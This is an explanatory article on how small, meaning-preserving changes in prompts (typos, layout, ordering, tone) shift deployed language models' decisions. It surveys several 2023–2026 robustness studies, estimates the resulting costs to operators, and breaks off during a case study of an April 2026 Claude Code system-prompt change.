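# Small prompt changes with large consequences in deployed AI systems

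## How a small change in a prompt can become a large loss

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies have built them into products that screen job applicants, advise patients, write software and shop online. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers: instructions, the user's message, and any documents or tool results the product adds. Two prompts that ask for the same thing can produce different answers even if they differ only in a typo, a synonym or the order of a list. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024), a study of models that sort texts into categories, found that one extra space at the end of a prompt could change the answer.

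Much security testing of AI systems concerns attackers who write inputs to make a model misbehave. A less familiar claim is that the highest risk in a deployed system can come from ordinary variation in its input, without any attacker. If that is right, a red team (people or programs that look for a system's failures before they cause harm) should spend a good part of its effort on text that looks harmless. The claim needs evidence that outputs change when nothing relevant in the input has changed, and that those changes cause more harm than the system's other failures.

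Researchers study this problem using perturbations, which are small, deliberate changes made to an input to see whether the output changes. A change is meaning-preserving if it leaves the facts, the task and the correct answer unchanged. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's output changes under meaning-preserving changes to its prompt.

### From text to an answer

Before a model processes a prompt, software splits the text into tokens. A token is a unit such as a word or a piece of a word (OpenAI, *Model Spec*, 2025). Models split text differently. For example, Llama-2-7B splits "Elements" into "Element" and "s", while Qwen3-8B keeps it whole (Qin, Wang and colleagues, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, 2026). A typo can therefore replace one common token with several odd fragments.

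The model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Its layers repeatedly mix these vectors arithmetically, then the model uses the vector at the last position, called the hidden state, to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

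A setting called temperature controls how the program picks a token. The program divides the scores by the temperature before it computes the probabilities, so a low temperature makes the highest-scoring token even more likely to be picked. At zero, the program always takes the most probable token. At 1, it draws at random according to the probabilities, so two runs of the same prompt can give different answers. This variation is called sampling noise, and anyone who measures prompt sensitivity has to compare it with that noise. Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026), in *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, did so by sending identical requests twice. In the models they ran on their own servers, between 2% and 9% of the decisions about table rows changed, although none of those models drew its answers at random.

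### Who writes a prompt

A prompt combines text from several parties, who may never meet. OpenAI gives every message a role: system messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, user messages from the person typing, and tool messages from programs such as a web search. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's counterpart to OpenAI's *Model Spec*, Askell and Carlsmith distinguish operators, who build products on Anthropic's platform, from users. They also mention third parties, whose interests the model should consider but whose instructions it need not follow.

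"System prompt" usually means the standing instructions that a developer or operator places before every conversation, though OpenAI would classify most of these as "developer" instructions. In a hiring product, the operator writes the system prompt, a recruiter is the user, and the applicant, a third party, supplies the résumé, which may be most of the text.

OpenAI ranks the roles by authority to determine whose instructions a model should follow, and tool results and quoted documents have no authority by default. Text without authority can still affect the model's output probabilities, because every token passes through the same layers. A résumé that contains no instructions, for example, can still change an applicant's score. No single party necessarily sees the whole prompt, either. Users may not know that developer messages exist, and developers may not know what OpenAI's system messages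 contain, so an operator can test one prompt and later unknowingly run a different one.

### How a choice flips

Suppose a lender's model must answer "approve" or "reject". The decision margin, as Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, define it for two candidate answers, is the difference between their log-probabilities:

m = log P(approve) − log P(reject)

If "approve" and "reject" are the only possible answers, P(approve) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin by which "approve" leads. An applicant with a margin of 0.1 has a probability of approval of about 52.5%. If rewording the application lowers the margin by 0.2, to −0.1, the probability drops to 47.5%, and a program that takes the more likely answer rejects the applicant. This is a flip, meaning a change in the final decision or action between two versions of the same input. For an applicant with a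 margin of 3, the same rewording lowers the probability from 95.3% to 94.3%, and the decision doesn't change.

For a borderline applicant at temperature 1, the decision is close to a coin toss under either wording, and the rewording changes the probability of each outcome by five percentage points. At temperature 0, the rewording alone determines the outcome. Lowering the temperature to make a system consistent removes sampling noise but not prompt sensitivity, which becomes harder to notice because repeated runs agree.

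*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, proves a general rule about when a label can flip. It can flip only if the original gap between the top two scores is no larger than the change in the top label's score plus the largest change in any other label's score. The proof assumes nothing about the classifier, so it also applies to a language model that chooses from a fixed list.

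The size of the shifts has to be measured by experiment. Zhang and colleagues rewrote requests about tables in 21 ways, such as by reordering the columns. For models that return a probability for each option, they predicted flip rates from the margin alone, assuming a small shift that hardly depended on the case. The predictions matched what they observed. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) added typos to French text or removed its accents. They also found that correct answers turned wrong mostly in the quarter of cases with the smallest margins, while overall accuracy fell by less than two points.

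Some shifts, however, are large and systematic. When Wang and colleagues inserted an irrelevant passage into yes-or-no questions about pictures, the new margin was roughly a × m + b, where m is the old margin. For the model LLaVA-1.5-7B on one benchmark, a was 0.55 and b was −1.05. These values reduce an old margin of about 1.9 to zero, so a "yes" with a probability as high as 87% would tend to become "no". In most of their settings, the shift was toward "no". These models were small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, but large shifts also occur in a current commercial product. GPT-6 Luna Decisions, an OpenAI model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of options, changed 14% of the row classifications it had made with at least 80% probability when Zhang and colleagues reversed the order of the options. A comfortable margin protects a case only against shifts smaller than that margin,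 and an operator seldom knows in advance how large the largest shift will be.

### Why equivalent wordings give different results

One might expect a model to convert two wordings of the same question into nearly the same numbers early on and to proceed alike from there. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, found otherwise. They treat the model as a function from a hidden state h to the log-probability of the next token. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point by a straight line. For two wordings whose hidden states differ by Δh, it gives approximately:

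|difference in log-probability| ≤ ‖gradient‖ × ‖Δh‖

The gradient measures how steeply the log-probability changes with the hidden state, and ‖Δh‖ is the distance between the two states. If the product of the gradient and this distance were close to zero, the two wordings would produce nearly equal probabilities. Liu and Chu found that equivalent prompts moved apart in language models, whereas pictures of the same class moved closer together through most of the network in an image classifier they trained for comparison. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance grew from almost 0 to about 70 across the layers, and the product rose even though the gradient shrank.

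The researchers also copied the hidden state from one wording's run into the other's. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average gap in log-probability between the two wordings was 2.49 before copying, or about a factor of twelve in probability. It fell to 1.66 with copying a quarter of the way through the network and to 0.73 with copying at three quarters. Some narrowing is almost guaranteed because the later layers then start from a shared state. The experiment shows that the difference is present in the hidden states, but not how it arose.

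The inequality only sets an upper limit on the gap, so a high limit allows a large gap but doesn't guarantee one. A straight-line approximation is also least reliable over long distances, as Liu and Chu report. They studied one token at a time in models of up to 4 billion parameters. Several of their twelve templates end right after the last answer option without asking for a letter, so part of the gap may reflect whether a model was about to print a letter at all.

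*Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis (Sadrieh, 2026), suggests that models respond differently to equivalent wordings partly because those wordings conflict during training. Each training example pushes a model's parameters up or down. When Sadrieh trained models on several phrasings of each task, at least two phrasings pushed in opposite directions on 57% of the parameters, and averaging cancelled about a fifth of the total push. Methods that resolve these conflicts nearly halved the variation per example in models with all parameters trainable. Sadrieh also found that 54% of the variability came from the interaction between a wording and the particular example. A phrasing that helps in one case can therefore hurt in another, so an operator cannot solve the problem by finding a single best wording.

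Qin and colleagues measure the effect in finer detail by masking the words of a question in every combination and recording how the score of the right answer changes. For example, the interaction between the two words of "green hand", an idiom for a beginner, is the score with both present, minus the score with "green" alone, minus the score with "hand" alone, plus the score with neither. This is what the pair contributes beyond its separate words. They then compare each sizeable interaction under two templates that differ in details such as letter case and separators, dividing the absolute difference by the average of the two magnitudes. Their metric is the average of this ratio over interactions, questions and pairs of templates. It ranges from 0, if no interaction changed, to 2, if every interaction vanished or reversed its sign.

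Fifty open models scored between 1.27 and 1.75. Most interactions were unstable even where the answer stayed the same, so a test that looks only at answers misses much of the movement. Four factors lowered the scores:

- fine-tuning, which is further training on instructions or dialogues;
- a larger number of parameters;
- a dense architecture, in which all parameters take part in every computation, as against a "mixture of experts", which routes each input through selected sub-networks;
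- worked examples in the prompt, with most of the benefit coming from the first one.

Qin and colleagues suggest that an example establishes what the task is, which fits the observation in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) that a prompt influences which task the model infers. All four factors mainly steadied interactions among a few words. Interactions among many words stayed unstable, which is a concern for decisions that depend on a combination of details. The method's interactions add up to the model's score by construction, so they redescribe the behaviour in greater detail without identifying its cause in the network. The method also does not predict when many shifted interactions will cancel out and when they will change the answer.

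### From a flip to a loss

A sensitive model can be harmless, and a fairly stable one can be expensive. What matters to the operator, and to the people whose cases it handles, is closer to this product:

loss = number of exposed cases × added error rate × cost per error

A hypothetical company makes 1,000,000 automated decisions a year. A certain phrase appears in the prompts for 2% of them, or 20,000, and raises the rate of a $500 error in those cases from 1% to 4%. This causes 600 additional errors a year, which cost the company $300,000. Average accuracy falls by only 0.06 percentage points, which would hardly show up in a routine accuracy test.

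The phrase may not be the company's highest risk. If the company's other decisions also go wrong 1% of the time, ordinary errors cost about $5 million a year, and the phrase adds 6% to that. To match the cost of ordinary errors, the phrase would have to occur in a third of all cases, raise the error rate to 51%, or affect decisions where each error costs about $8,300. Any of these is possible, but showing that the phrase flips outputs does not establish any of them.

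The added error rate also differs from the flip rate. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, about a third of each model's row decisions changed under at least one table rewrite, but accuracy changed much less because the flips affected right decisions about as often as wrong ones. Such flips create individual instability, the chance that one person's case gets a different decision because of a change that should not matter. If the flips mostly go in one direction, they can also create a group gap, a difference in average outcome between kinds of input, such as formal and informal writing.

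Rewording a prompt can lose a company money without changing the system's accuracy, because some errors cost more than others. Suppose a rewording turns 100 wrong rejections into correct approvals and 100 correct rejections into wrong approvals. Accuracy stays the same, but if a wrong rejection costs $50 and a wrong approval costs $500, the company is $45,000 worse off.

Automation raises the number of exposed cases and removes the employee who might have noticed an odd decision. Price is no longer much of a barrier, since the commercial models in the anomaly-detection tests by Zhang and colleagues cost between $16 and $68 per million decisions. Automation also changes how errors cluster. If 100 clerks share the 20,000 exposed cases and each has a one-in-a-hundred chance of misunderstanding the phrase, then in a typical year about one clerk misunderstands it and makes six additional errors.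 If a single model with the same one-in-a-hundred chance handles every case, the expected number is still six a year, but on average one year in a hundred has 600 additional errors and the rest have none. No second clerk would decide differently and expose the mistake. If several lenders use that model, an applicant wrongly rejected by one may meet the same error at the next.

Review lowers the added error rate if it reaches the right cases. In *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026), a study of medical image models, withholding the most uncertain fifth of the answers lowered the share of wrong answers from 8.6% to 3.3% and the share of flips from 12.1% to 5.7%. Sending only doubtful cases to a person takes much less work than checking everything, but it misses confident mistakes. In two of the three tasks that Zhang and colleagues studied, 17% to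 23% of the decisions of models that return probabilities were wrong and stayed the same under every rewrite of the table. Confidence in these decisions was almost as high as in the stable correct ones. Review of doubtful cases would also miss errors caused by a phrase that pushes a case far past the boundary.

An error costs less if it can be reversed. OpenAI warns that some actions by a model, such as sending an email or deleting a file, are difficult or impossible to undo. If the invented company could correct each wrong decision for $50, and every affected customer complained in time, its loss would fall from $300,000 to $30,000. If half of those customers never learned of the error, the loss would be $165,000.

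## How much current models vary when only the wording changes

To estimate the added error rate, an operator needs to know how much a model's answers change when only the wording of the prompt does. Published figures range from almost nothing to 76 percentage points. Much of the variation comes from differences in what researchers count as a small change and how they grade the answers.

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the words of each task and changed only the layout, such as the capitals in a label like "Answer", the punctuation after it, or whether options were marked with letters or Roman numerals. For each of 53 tasks, they sampled plausible layouts and measured the gap between the best and the worst accuracy. The median gap was 7.5 points, and the largest, for the open model LLaMA-2-13B, was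 76. GPT-3.5, a commercial model of that time, had a median gap of 6.4 points and a largest gap of 56.

The gap between the best and worst layouts can only grow as researchers try more of them, so these figures describe unlucky cases more than typical ones. An operator can't avoid bad layouts by copying one that suits another model. When one of the 13B and 70B versions of LLaMA-2 beat the other by at least two points under one layout, the other won by at least two points under a different layout 14% of the time.

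### Typos, padding and paraphrases in newer models

Newer models might have outgrown the problem. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, a project led from Meta, tested eight of them on six sets of multiple-choice questions, including school science, logic and graduate-level science. They made four kinds of change:

- word-level changes, such as typos, split or merged words, extra spaces, and the deletion of common words like "of";
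- padding, meaning five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at the start and end of the prompt;
- augmentation, meaning an added persona, emotional phrase or explanation;
- paraphrases of the question, written by GPT-4o.

To check that the changes preserved meaning, the researchers had GPT-5 compare 2,400 original questions with versions altered by the four word-level changes most likely to do damage. GPT-5 found that five altered questions had lost information needed for the answer, so 99.8% passed. In one kind of failure, splitting the phrase "greater than" obscured the question's logic.

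That rate may be too favourable. Three human experts labelled a smaller sample, and GPT-5 agreed with them on 94% of it. Since GPT-5 flagged almost nothing, most of the disagreements were presumably over questions where the experts saw a loss of meaning and GPT-5 did not. If so, the share of damaged questions could be closer to 6% than to 0.2%, and that damage would explain some of the lost accuracy. The default setting also gave each word a 50% chance of a typo, a far higher rate than most people's.

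The table below shows how many percentage points accuracy fell under the most damaging change of each kind. The figures are averages over the six question sets, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 73.97 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
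| Qwen3 32B | 81.53 | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.41 | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48 | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Word-level changes lowered every model's score, and the commercial models were not clearly more robust than the open ones. The size of the drop depended on the edit. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points from random runs of extra spaces in the text, 4.3 from typos, 1.9 from split words and only 0.2 from spaces around punctuation. Paraphrases, probably the most common variation in real use, lowered most models' scores by less than one point. GPT-5 was an exception, though the researchers ran it with minimal thinking, a setting that allows very little reasoning before it answers.

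Romanou and colleagues report that average performance fell by as much as about 21%. That figure comes from Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model in the test, whose accuracy fell from 43.5% to 21.9% when quotation marks surrounded the prompt. With worked examples in the prompt, the same quotation marks lowered its accuracy from 33.1% to 10.7%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A confused model should still do about as well as guessing, so the likelier explanation is that many outputs contained no answer the grading program could find, since the program accepted only a letter inside a special tag.

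Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy but gave it little protection against changes in wording, even though a model that reasons can work out what a garbled question means before it answers. Three word-level changes lowered Opus 4.5's accuracy by 2.79 points without reasoning and by 2.38 points with it. The older GPT-4o lost more accuracy in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026). On 100 school mathematics problems, reasoning raised its accuracy from 42% to 90%, but typos that swapped letters reduced it to 70%.

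In Qwen3 8B, some pairs of changes lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by about 45%, far more than either change did alone. Applying the same two changes in a different order also affected the result. Real messages often combine typos, odd spacing and pasted text, so tests that make one change at a time can understate the effect.

A single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, though one swap between two neighbours with similar scores was enough to count. Line breaks and quotation marks disturbed the order most, with a rank correlation of 0.63 to 0.67 between the rankings before and after (1 would mean an identical order). Spaces around punctuation left a correlation of 0.91. The researchers ran each version only once, so sampling noise may have caused some of the swaps. Even so, a company choosing between two models that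 are a point or two apart cannot settle the choice with a single score from a single wording.

### How much of the variation comes from the prompt

A model's results vary for two main reasons. Some questions are harder than others, and the same question can come out right under one wording and wrong under another. Romanou and colleagues separate the two with a standard result from statistics, the law of total variance. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then:

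total variance of Y = variance between the questions' average scores + average variance within a question

The first term measures item difficulty, and the second measures the effect of the prompt. The brittleness score is the second term divided by the total.

On a test with two questions, each in many variants, a model might always get the first question right and get the second right on half of its variants. Overall, 75% of the answers are right, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The questions' average scores are 1 and 0.5, each 0.25 from the overall average, so the variance between questions is 0.25² = 0.0625. The variance within the first question is 0 and the variance within the second is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, for an average of 0.125. The prompt therefore accounts for 0.125 / 0.1875, or two thirds, of the variance.

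By this measure, the prompt accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These shares show where a model's variation comes from, not how often it makes errors. If the test above gains a third question that the model always gets wrong, the prompt's share drops from two thirds to one third, even though the model handles the second question as before. A model that gets 99% of the variants of every question right has a prompt share of 100%, because no question is harder than any other. To estimate losses, an operator needs the absolute number of errors that wording changes add.

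The prompt's share is also an upper bound, because it can include sampling noise. If the model would get the second question right only half the time even with identical wording, the calculation would still assign two thirds of the variance to the prompt. To separate out the noise, researchers have to run each variant several times and add a third term for the variation between identical runs. Romanou and colleagues derive this longer formula but assume the third term is close to zero, which is doubtful for commercial models that give different answers to identical requests. The score can also understate instability, because Y stays at 0 when a rewording moves a model from one wrong answer to another.

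### Whether the grading creates the effect

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid grading. For multiple-choice questions, researchers often compare the probabilities a model assigns to the options without reading the answer it would write. For open questions, they often use a program that looks for an exact pattern. Both methods can mark a correct answer wrong. For example, a model that is about to write "I have chosen option B" may assign a low probability to "B" as the next token.

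Hua and colleagues tested seven models with twelve prompt templates for each set of questions. The multiple-choice templates differed in their instructions, in how they labelled the options, and in whether they asked for a particular answer format. They graded the results in the usual way and then again with an LLM judge. The judge, a language model called Gemini 2.0 Flash, received the question, the reference answer and the tested model's full response, and decided whether the response matched the reference answer.

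On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of the open model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the usual grading, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Under the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17 under the judge, which must be an error, because twelve scores with that range have a standard deviation of at least 0.035.) The judge also raised the average correlation between different templates' rankings of four open models from 0.30 to 0.92. It made little difference on MATH, a set of competition problems where the usual program already recognised equivalent mathematical expressions.

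This objection also applies to the 76-point figure, because Sclar and colleagues scored their models mainly by ranking the answer options. It applies less to the word-level results for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, because those models wrote out their answers and kept most of their accuracy under the other changes. Typos can make a model misread a question, whereas Hua and colleagues changed only the text around the questions.

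Human labels collected by Hua and colleagues show that wording still affects whether answers are correct. Three students checked the answers to 50 questions from each of six sets, under all twelve templates. Overall, 73% of questions were answered consistently right or consistently wrong, while the other 27% were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. The share that changed was 14% on ARC-Challenge, where the standard deviation had almost disappeared, and 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Hua and colleagues cite these figures as evidence of stability.

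The 27% figure has its own weaknesses. One odd result among twelve breaks perfect agreement, so the chance that a given pair of templates disagrees is lower. The study did not compare these results with repeated runs of an identical prompt, and in MATH the worked examples changed along with the template. Still, people labeled the results after reading the full answers, so rigid grading cannot explain these changes.

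### Why a steady average can hide flips

Accuracy can have a small standard deviation across wordings even when many answers change, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a model is right or wrong at random under each wording on 14% of a test's 1,000 questions, and its answers to the rest never change. The standard deviation of its accuracy is then √(0.14 × 0.25 / 1,000), or about 0.006, which is close to the 0.005 for Gemma-2.

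The average is usually the right quantity for comparing models, and the judge's figures are reassuring for that purpose. But the average doesn't show how much an individual result changes with the wording, which matters more to an applicant or a patient.

The same pattern appears in a more recent model doing longer tasks. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on 45 hard programming tasks through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. The model solved between 34 and 37 tasks in every setting of the assistant. But with a year-old release of the software, outcomes differed from the control runs in 12 of 135 comparisons. The control runs, which used identical settings, differed from each other in 6 of 135. This experiment changed the software around the model rather than the wording of a request, and six extra differences are too few for a precise estimate.

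### Who reads the answer

An LLM judge measures whether a person would accept an answer, but in many products another program processes the answer first. Suppose an insurer's software expects a field containing either "approve" or "reject", and the model writes "This claim looks fine to me." A judge would count that as a correct approval, but the software would find no valid value, and the claim might stall or be rejected by default. The customer would then suffer the same delay or loss as if the model had misjudged the claim.

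Strict grading is therefore appropriate when it works like the software that will read the output. A general-purpose matching program can be stricter or more lenient than the one in the product, so an operator should grade with the product's own code where possible. Comparing option probabilities makes sense for products that choose that way, such as GPT-6 Luna Decisions, but it is a poor way to measure how a chatbot behaves.

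When Romanou and colleagues made word-level changes to short coding tasks, the models copied the errors into their code, writing "numbe r" for "number", for instance. The share of tasks that Qwen3 32B solved fell from 37.2% to 0.9%. The code didn't run, but a human reader could often still have recognised the intended logic, so a judge that looked only at the logic would have hidden the failure.

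Language models used as judges are also sensitive to prompt wording. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same material to grade under five wordings of the grading instructions. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Agreement was 0.89 across repeated runs of an identical instruction but averaged only 0.40 across the five wordings. Ten human annotators who worked from the same reworded instructions scored 0.80, so the instructions were clear enough for people to apply fairly consistently.

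When judges checked answers against a reference, the average was 0.47, with a range from 0.20 for Qwen3-VL to 0.85 for GPT-oss-120B. These judges gave marks from 1 to 5, which leaves more room for disagreement than the yes-or-no match that Hua and colleagues asked for. This criticism doesn't undermine their main result, because an erratic judge would have added variation between templates, and a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave nearly the same scores as the first. The problem is more serious for summaries, conversations and other work without a single right answer.

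### Business software and identical prompts

Support desks produce a good deal of that kind of work. Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications*, built a test for it at ServiceNow, a company that sells software for such desks. They began with 420 IT problems, such as a file-sharing service that will not synchronise. From each problem they generated material for four tasks: summarising a support case, summarising a chat, answering a question from documents, and filling in the fields of a form. Eleven models did the tasks with the original prompts and with five kinds of perturbation:

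- general edits to spelling, spacing, punctuation, capitals, phrasing or tone;
- a different order of instructions, documents or list items;
- a required output format, such as JSON or XML, instead of a free answer;
- translation of the whole task into another language;
- a mixture of languages, with English instructions, a case in one language and an answer in another.

The scoring has two stages. GPT-4.1, acting as judge, first compares the original and the new response. The content delta is the share of pairs with a meaningful difference. For those pairs, the researchers compare measures of quality, such as whether a summary is complete and faithful to its source. The quality delta is the share of the differing pairs in which at least one measure changed. The overall score is:

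score = 1 − (content delta × quality delta)

If 50 of 100 pairs differ in content and 15 of those 50 also differ in quality, the score is 1 − (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.85, which is reported as 85. The product, 0.15, is the share of all pairs that differ in both content and quality. It includes pairs in which quality improved, so a score of 85 doesn't mean that 15% of the responses got worse.

As a baseline, the researchers sent each model the same prompts twice and scored these pairs the same way as the reworded ones. The table shows some of the results.

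| Model | Identical prompts | General edits | Changed order | Mixed languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 93.27 | 90.68 | 91.22 | 90.56 |
| GPT 4.1 | 95.31 | 90.07 | 86.89 | 91.36 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 98.32 | 92.49 | 78.92 | 87.66 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 93.54 | 88.21 | 73.00 | 88.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.80 | 76.15 | 63.33 | 53.40 |
| Average of 11 models | 94.32 | 85.51 | 76.33 | 82.06 |

After general edits to the prompt, 9.3% of GPT 5.2's responses changed in content and quality, compared with a baseline of 6.7% when the prompt was exactly the same. The edits therefore added only 2.6 points. The baseline includes inconsistency in the judge as well as sampling noise in the model. The edits mattered more for the average model, whose share of changed responses rose from 5.7% to 14.5%.

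Bogavelli and colleagues report drops of up to 40 points from "minor perturbations". The largest was for Llama 3.1 8B, whose score fell from 92.80 on identical prompts to 53.40 with mixed languages. That test involved translating a support case and requesting the answer in a third language, which is a substantial change, and the researchers didn't have people check the translated cases. General edits, which are closer to the typos and rewordings in everyday messages, lowered the same model's score by 16.65 points.

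Reordering a prompt hurt performance more on average than rewording it, and the effects were very uneven. GPT OSS 120B averaged 73.00, but its scores across five runs had a standard deviation of almost 21 points, so a single run could have made it look either robust or very poor. The operator usually controls the order of instructions and documents, so an employee who rearranges a template may cause a bigger change than thousands of customers who misspell words.

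The overall scores hid failures in particular output formats. Ministral 3 8B ranked third overall, ahead of several much larger models. It scored 92.03 when writing JSON, a common format for passing data between programs, but 58.03 when writing YAML, which serves a similar purpose. Mistral Small 3.2 scored 85.56 in JSON and 35.00 in XML, and Gemma 3 12B produced no valid XML. A company could avoid these failures by testing the format its software uses, but it couldn't predict them from a model's size or general robustness.

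### Tone and computing cost

Changing a prompt's wording can change the price of a response even if the answer stays the same, because companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token, including every token the model writes. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Dobariya (2026) combined seven prefixes with 570 multiple-choice questions and ran every combination ten times on four models. The prefixes were all about 20 words long and ranged from flattery to a threat to delete the model's environment.

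Accuracy differed by at most three points between tones, but response length differed much more. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite averaged 2,195 tokens per response after the polite prefix and 1,222, or 44.3% fewer, after the neutral one. In GPT-4o, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the shortest responses were 13% to 23% shorter than the longest.

The experiment doesn't isolate tone, because the prefixes also contained different instructions. The neutral one requested "the single letter" of the answer, the rude one told the model not to add extra text, and the polite one asked it to evaluate the question carefully. Every hostile prefix demanded speed or brevity. The flattering and very polite prefixes contained no such request, and their average response lengths differed by less than 4% in all four models. Both of those tones are friendly, so the comparison doesn't show what rudeness would do without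 a demand for a short answer. Much of the measured effect may come from models following instructions about length.

The evidence that rudeness improves accuracy is weaker still. *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*, a *Fortune* article by Quiroz-Gutierrez, reports that an earlier study by the same researchers used 50 questions and found GPT-4o four points more accurate after very rude prompts than after very polite ones. In the later study, which used 570 questions and new prefixes, accuracy was 0.3 points lower after very rude prompts than after very polite ones.

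The extra cost is small for a single product. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million output tokens, the widest gap that Kumar and Dobariya measured would add about $970 to the cost of a million requests. But longer answers also take more time, and the cost adds up for a provider that serves billions of requests. An operator can limit the variation by stating the desired length in the system prompt. The system prompt in this experiment worked against this by asking for step-by-step reasoning on every question.

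### Models from the second half of 2026

Most of the models in these tests already have successors. The broadest test of newer models is Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models, 16 of them released after the researchers finished collecting questions in late July. The questions are simple for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. They come in 136 families, each with one original and three close variants.

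The researchers ran every question six times and estimated the chance that a model would succeed on four runs of each of the four variants, sixteen tries in all. This standard is demanding because even occasional errors lower the score sharply. A model that gets five of six runs right is 83% accurate on a single try, but its chance of four successes is 33%, since only five of the 15 ways to pick four of those runs avoid the wrong one. The family score is the product of these chances over the four variants.

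The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. On average, they succeeded on all sixteen tries in 85.8% of families, and the best model did so in 92.4%. If every try had an independent 97% chance of success, the average would be only about 61%, so the failures must cluster in a minority of families. Even in those families, each model succeeded at least once.

These figures do not estimate prompt sensitivity in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed, so the set is harder for models than a random sample of easy questions. A variant may also have a different correct answer from the original, which makes it a related task rather than a rewording. Pictures appear in 58% of the questions, and visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which suggests that text-only products would do better.

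Results vary more on open-ended tasks. *AlienBench* (2026) asked models to describe a creature from another planet and scored how much its structure differed from familiar life. It used six wordings of the request, which differed in details such as "imagine" or "envision", and "creature" or "organism". Across these wordings, the average score of GPT-6 Astra ranged from 2.13 to 5.07, and that of Claude Opus 5.5 from 3.80 to 6.57. Each wording had only ten responses per model, so chance may explain part of the spread. A less original creature is not an error, but a company comparing models for creative work could reach a different conclusion if it used a different verb in the prompt.

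Some tests find no overall shift from rewording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) examined which problem models choose to deal with first. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote 285 decision questions in natural English, and 262 rewrites remained after two other models screened them. Across the four models tested, the paraphrases caused no statistically reliable change in how often a model put the subject of the question first. The researchers caution that other rewordings might still have an effect. They also compared only overall rates, which would not reveal decisions that flipped in opposite directions and cancelled out.

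## Two lines in the Claude Code system prompt, April 2026

Tests like these measure how much wording can change a model's output, but not how those changes affect people who use the product. One of the best-documented cases from actual use concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. A programmer gives it a task, such as fixing a bug, and the model alternates between writing text and making tool calls, which are requests to the surrounding software to read a file, run a command or edit code. Anthropic writes the system prompt, so one edit can affect a very large number of users at once.

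In April 2026, Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, this made the model smarter on hard problems but used more output tokens. Along with other measures, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction limiting text to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, "unless the task requires more detail".

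Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality, and Anthropic shipped the limits with the new model on 16 April. While investigating user complaints, its engineers then ran ablations, removing lines from the system prompt to measure each line's effect, and used a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limits on 20 April.

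The limits were not a meaning-preserving change, because they asked for shorter text. But they were not supposed to affect whether the code worked.

Anthropic does not say whether "3%" means percentage points or a relative decline. If the model had solved 60% of the tasks, its new score would be 57% in the first case and 58.2% in the second. Anthropic also does not name the evaluation or report its sampling noise. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports variation of up to 3% between runs on one test of multi-step tool use. It can take thousands of test runs to distinguish a three-point drop from chance, and running more evaluations makes it more likely that one will show a drop by chance. A drop in two models at once is harder to attribute to chance, and removing the limits had little downside for Anthropic even if the evidence was uncertain.

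### Two faults that were not about wording

Users had been complaining since early March, and Anthropic traced the complaints to three separate changes.

| Change | In effect | Days | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | 34 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | 15 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
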